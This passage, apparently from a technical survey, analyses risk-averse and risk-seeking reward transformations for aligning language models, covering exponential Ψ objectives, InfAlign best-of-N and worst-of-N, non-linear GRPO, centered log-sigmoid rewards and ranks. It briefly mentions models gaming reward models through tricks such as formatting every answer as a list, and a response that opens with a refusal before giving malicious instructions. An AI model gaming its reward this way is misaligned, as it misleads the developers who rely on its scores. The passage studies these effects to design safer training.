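The new benchmark is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the comparison policy, even though the objective is risk-averse, so it is fairly high. In the running example with λ = 2, b_μ is 1.522 and c* is 0.815. With β = 2, the exponential Ψ gives the policy (0.004, 0.350, 0.647), compared with (0.133, 0.401, 0.466) for entropic risk. The two policies coincide if the Ψ objective uses β = 8.23 instead, or if every comparison is against a single response worth 0.815.

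With the benchmark fixed, the objective is linear in the policy except for the negative KL term, which is strictly concave. The objective therefore has only one maximum, which changes smoothly with β and λ. In the earlier example with two responses, λ = 10 and β = 1, training on entropic risk stopped at a policy that gave the bad response 44% of the time. Under the exponential Ψ, the maximum gives the bad response a probability of about exp(−1,101), which is far more cautious than necessary. Raising that probability to 44% would take a β of about 4,900, so a β that works for DPO may be much too small here.

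When preferences are certain, the exponential Ψ keeps a response that always wins from taking over the policy, because Ψ never exceeds 1/λ. But Ψ goes to minus infinity as q goes to 0, so a response that always loses to some comparison response gets zero probability at any β. The risk-seeking version, with −γ in place of λ, has the opposite problem, since a response that always wins can take over the policy.

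#### A DPO-style loss with the fixed benchmark

Inverting the transformed reward leads to the same margin as in the entropic DPO loss,

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = (1/λ) log[ (κ − h(y₂)) / (κ − h(y₁)) ],

but with a different rule for κ. For the optimal policy, exp(−λ(r(y) − b_μ)) = λ(κ − h(y)). The definition of b_μ means that exp(λ(r(Y′) − b_μ)) averages to 1 under μ, so

E_μ[ 1/(κ − h(Y′)) ] = λ.

As κ rises from the largest h among the comparison responses, the left side falls from infinity to 0. So every policy that gives each comparison response some probability has exactly one valid κ, and it exceeds h for all of those responses. This loss therefore stays defined as long as the annotated responses come from μ and the average is exact, whereas the entropic loss could become undefined when h went above κ. Fitting the choice probabilities perfectly also identifies the optimal policy, because only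 one policy can reproduce them under the condition on κ. In the running example with λ = 2, κ is 1.517, the values of κ − h are 10.50, 1.42 and 0.19, and their reciprocals average to 2.

The average is over μ, so a developer can store responses once and recompute only their probabilities during training. But the best responses dominate the average, so the two responses in a typical preference pair would give a poor estimate of it.

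#### Letting the comparison policy move

The original IPO objective keeps μ fixed, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimizing the IPO loss on newly generated pairs instead finds a Nash equilibrium through self-play, meaning that no other policy does better against the resulting policy than that policy does against itself.

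Using the trained policy as μ does not turn the exponential Ψ into entropic risk, because the benchmark is then the trained policy's risk-seeking certainty equivalent instead of its risk-averse one. In the running example with λ = β = 2, the policy that is optimal against itself gives the good response 79% of the time and the bad one about once in 70,000 samples.

### Transforming rewards for best-of-N and worst-of-N

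*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) accounts for how people use a model. A developer may draw N responses and keep the best. An attacker may try N times to get a harmful answer and need only one success, so the worst of N matters to the defender. InfAlign maximizes W − β KL(π‖π_ref), where W is the trained model's win rate over the reference model after a procedure like these is applied to both.

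Their first result is that some transformed reward makes this an ordinary KL-penalized problem. This alone adds little information, since any policy is the Gibbs policy of its own implied reward. The useful result is a pair of coupled equations for the policy and the transformed reward. These equations are the first-order condition for a general risk functional, applied to W, and the transformed reward is ∂W/∂π(y) at the optimal policy.

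To make the equations solvable, Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's reward with its rank, the share of reference responses with lower rewards, counting ties as half. Apart from ties, this is the quantile that QRPO uses. With no inference-time procedure, the rank is the transformed reward, which gives the IPO solution for a judge who always picks the response with the higher reward.

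Let F(u) be the probability that the trained policy gives a response with rank at most u. The slope of the transformed reward is then

N² u^(N−1) F(u)^(N−1) for best-of-N, and
N² (1 − u)^(N−1) (1 − F(u))^(N−1) for worst-of-N.

The best-of-N objective is risk-seeking because its slope increases with rank. At the reference policy with N = 4, the slope is 0.25 at the median and 8.5 at rank 0.9. The worst-of-N slope is the mirror image and decreases with rank, so that objective is risk-averse.

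The best-of-N win rate is concave in the policy and has a single optimum, while the worst-of-N win rate is convex, and training on it can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose a better and a worse response are equally likely under the reference policy. If the policy gives the worse one with probability p, the worst-of-N win rate is (1 − p)^N/2 plus a constant. With N = 10 and β = 0.5, gradient ascent from the reference policy stops at p = 0.495, but the optimal p is about 1/22,000.

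#### A fixed transformation of ranks

Balashankar and colleagues' practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, avoids solving the coupled equations for each model by applying a fixed function to the ranks and training on the result. As with the exponential Ψ, the reward then depends only on the reference and not on the trained policy, which removes the local maxima.

Ranks have the same distribution for every prompt, so one can calculate the win rate and KL divergence for any candidate function with one-dimensional integrals before training a model. The function exp(10u) came close to the solution of the coupled equations for best-of-4, and −exp(−10u) came close for worst-of-4. The second function is exponential utility applied to ranks, with λ = 10.

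They tested the method with PaLM-2 S, estimating ranks from 100 reference responses per prompt. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the results, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time. Compared with the best competing method, which included IPO and two methods that train a model to imitate best-of-N, the gains were:

| Task | Measure | Largest gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Best of 4 | 3% |
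| Reddit summaries | Best of 4 | 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Worst of 4 | 5% |

These are the largest gains across a range of KL levels, so a typical gain is smaller. The worst-of-4 result is encouraging for risk aversion, but four attempts are too few to reveal much about rare failures. Like QRPO's quantiles, ranks also do not measure how bad the worst responses are.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They added a fixed phrase to preferred responses in the reward model's training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated reward model chose correctly more often than the uncalibrated one. But their lemma shows that converting rewards to ranks preserves their order, so exact calibration cannot change which of two responses scores higher. The improvement must come from ties or from how they trained the calibrated model.

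### Recomputing the transformed reward during training

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* returns to the policy-dependent objective and solves it iteratively. At each step, the algorithm samples several responses, estimates the marginal reward from them, and passes it to GRPO as an ordinary reward. When the objective is the expected reward of the best of N responses, the marginal reward has slope N C(r)^(N−1), where C(r) is the share of the policy's responses with reward at most r. The algorithm can estimate this slope by sorting the sampled rewards.

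The exact updates are much like those of Flow Density Control. The method does not need ranks, so it keeps the size of reward differences, and it can combine several reward functions. The paper combined two rewards to train one model for users with conflicting tastes. One reward favored responses of about 50 tokens, and the other favored responses of about 150. Ordinary GRPO on the average of the two rewards produced medium-length responses that suited neither group. Training for best-of-N produced both short and long responses, so each user could choose between them. With helpfulness and harmlessness as the two rewards, the method improved the trade-off when users drew four responses, but not when they drew one.

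The paper proves that exact updates converge exponentially fast for concave objectives. This covers best-of-N and risk-seeking entropic risk but not worst-of-N. The experiments include no risk-averse objective. The guarantee for estimated updates is also weak at realistic sample sizes. For best-of-4 with rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.1 and the paper's 8 samples per prompt, the bound on the remaining error is 360, although no policy can score above 1. The theory therefore does not explain the good experimental results with 8 samples.

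### The constant that comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley–Terry model determines the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. This constant does not affect the Gibbs policy, but Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that it does affect a fixed nonlinear function of the reward.

With the transformation log σ(r), two sets of scores that fit the preference data equally well can give very different optimal policies. If the reward model scores the three responses in the running example −5, −4 and −3, the gaps between the transformed rewards are 0.99 and 0.97, and the optimal policy is almost the Gibbs policy. If it scores them 5, 6 and 7, the gaps are 0.004 and 0.002, and the optimal policy is almost the reference policy.

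An optimized certainty equivalent computed separately for each prompt does not have this problem, because its benchmark shifts by the same constant as the rewards. Ψ-preference objectives also avoid it, because they depend only on choice probabilities.

#### Centering on a reference response

Wang and colleagues keep the log-sigmoid and subtract the reward of a reference response first:

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)).

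They derive it from the goal of sampling from the reference policy conditioned on the response being good, where each response is either good or not. By Bayes' rule, the target policy is proportional to π_ref(y) times the probability that y is good. The Gibbs formula gives this policy at β = 1 if the reward is the logarithm of that probability. If "good" means that an annotator prefers y to y_ref, the probability is σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)), so the reward is log σ(r(y) − r(y_ref)). In Azar and colleagues' terms, this is Ψ(q) = log q with a comparison policy that always gives y_ref.

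The transformation reduces the reward for further improvement once a response is good enough. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the better one by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. The transformation also favors balanced responses when a developer adds up several rewards. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness has the same raw total as one that beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Training on the transformed total multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by 1.8, relative to the reference policy.

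Wang and colleagues tested the transformed reward on a small PaLM-2 model. For harmlessness, the reference reward was that of a refusal such as "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt. According to two separate judges, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the untransformed reward at every KL level. Models trained on it produced fewer responses with very low or very high rewards, and relied less on tricks such as formatting every answer as a list.

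They also tested centering and the log-sigmoid separately. Centering alone made no difference, as the theory predicts, since it only subtracts a constant for each prompt. The log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward, which is good evidence that the undetermined constant matters in practice.

The log-sigmoid, though, protects only mildly against bad responses. Its slope never exceeds 1, so at a given β it never separates two responses more than the raw reward does. It becomes more cautious only when β is also lowered. In the running example, with the good response as the reference, the log-sigmoid at β = 1.40 gives about the same KL divergence as the Gibbs policy at β = 2, and the probability of the bad response is 0.179 instead of 0.186.

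*PITA* (2025), which guides a model's outputs without retraining it, also measures rewards relative to a reference completion. It recovers the difference in reward from the log-odds of a preference and doesn't transform it further, so centering the rewards is harmless but doesn't affect risk.

#### Using ranks

Ranks stay the same under any increasing transformation of the reward, so they remove errors in the reward model's scale as well as the constant. But ranks also discard real information about how much better one response is than another.

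A response can have a high win rate and still be unacceptable. In an example from *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), a response that opens with a refusal and then provides malicious instructions may beat one that provides them directly.

They also derive a formula that helps in choosing between transformations. If a developer trains on a transformed reward g but cares about another reward r′, the best policy for g changes the average of r′ by

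Cov_ref( r′(Y), exp(g(Y)/β)/Z ).

The covariance is under the reference policy, so one can estimate it before training. The reward r′ could, for example, equal 1 for harmful responses and 0 for others. In the experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-N came close to the highest reward possible at each KL level, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. Such calculations show what a transformation could achieve, but a trained model may achieve much less.

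The following table compares the approaches when one applies them separately to each prompt.

| Approach | What it measures rewards from | Does it matter how bad a very bad response is? | Single optimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse optimized certainty equivalent | A benchmark that moves with the trained policy | Yes | Not always |
| Exponential Ψ | A benchmark set by the comparison policy | Yes, very strongly | Yes |
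| Centered log-sigmoid | One reference response or quantile | Yes, about as much as under expected reward | Yes |
| Fixed function of ranks | The order of the reference policy's responses | No | Yes |

#### Pooling risk over prompts

A moving benchmark cancels a constant added to one prompt's rewards only if each prompt has its own benchmark. If a developer instead applies entropic risk to the rewards from all prompts together, with the KL penalty outside the risk measure, all prompts share one benchmark and the constant no longer cancels.

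When two equally common prompts each have the three responses of the running example, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, λ = 1 and β = 2, the optimal policy is (0.141, 0.357, 0.502) on both. Adding 10 to every reward on the second prompt doesn't change any annotator's choices, but it does change the optimal policy, which is now (0.010, 0.234, 0.757) on the first prompt and almost exactly the reference on the second. If the KL penalty were inside the risk measure, the Gibbs policy would still be optimal on both prompts.

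Chaudhary and colleagues' method, which pools its tail over prompts, is vulnerable to the same problem. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that the choice of constants can make differences between prompts account for any share of the variance in reward, from none to almost all, without changing the Bradley–Terry loss.

Centering each prompt or using ranks removes real differences between prompts along with the accidental ones. A bad answer to a medical question then counts no more than a bad suggestion for a pet's name. To keep the real differences, a developer needs data that compare prompts. As *Poolwise* notes, fitting a reward model to absolute ratings penalizes arbitrary shifts. But the ratings must mean the same thing on every prompt, so annotators must judge how much is at stake as well as which response is better.
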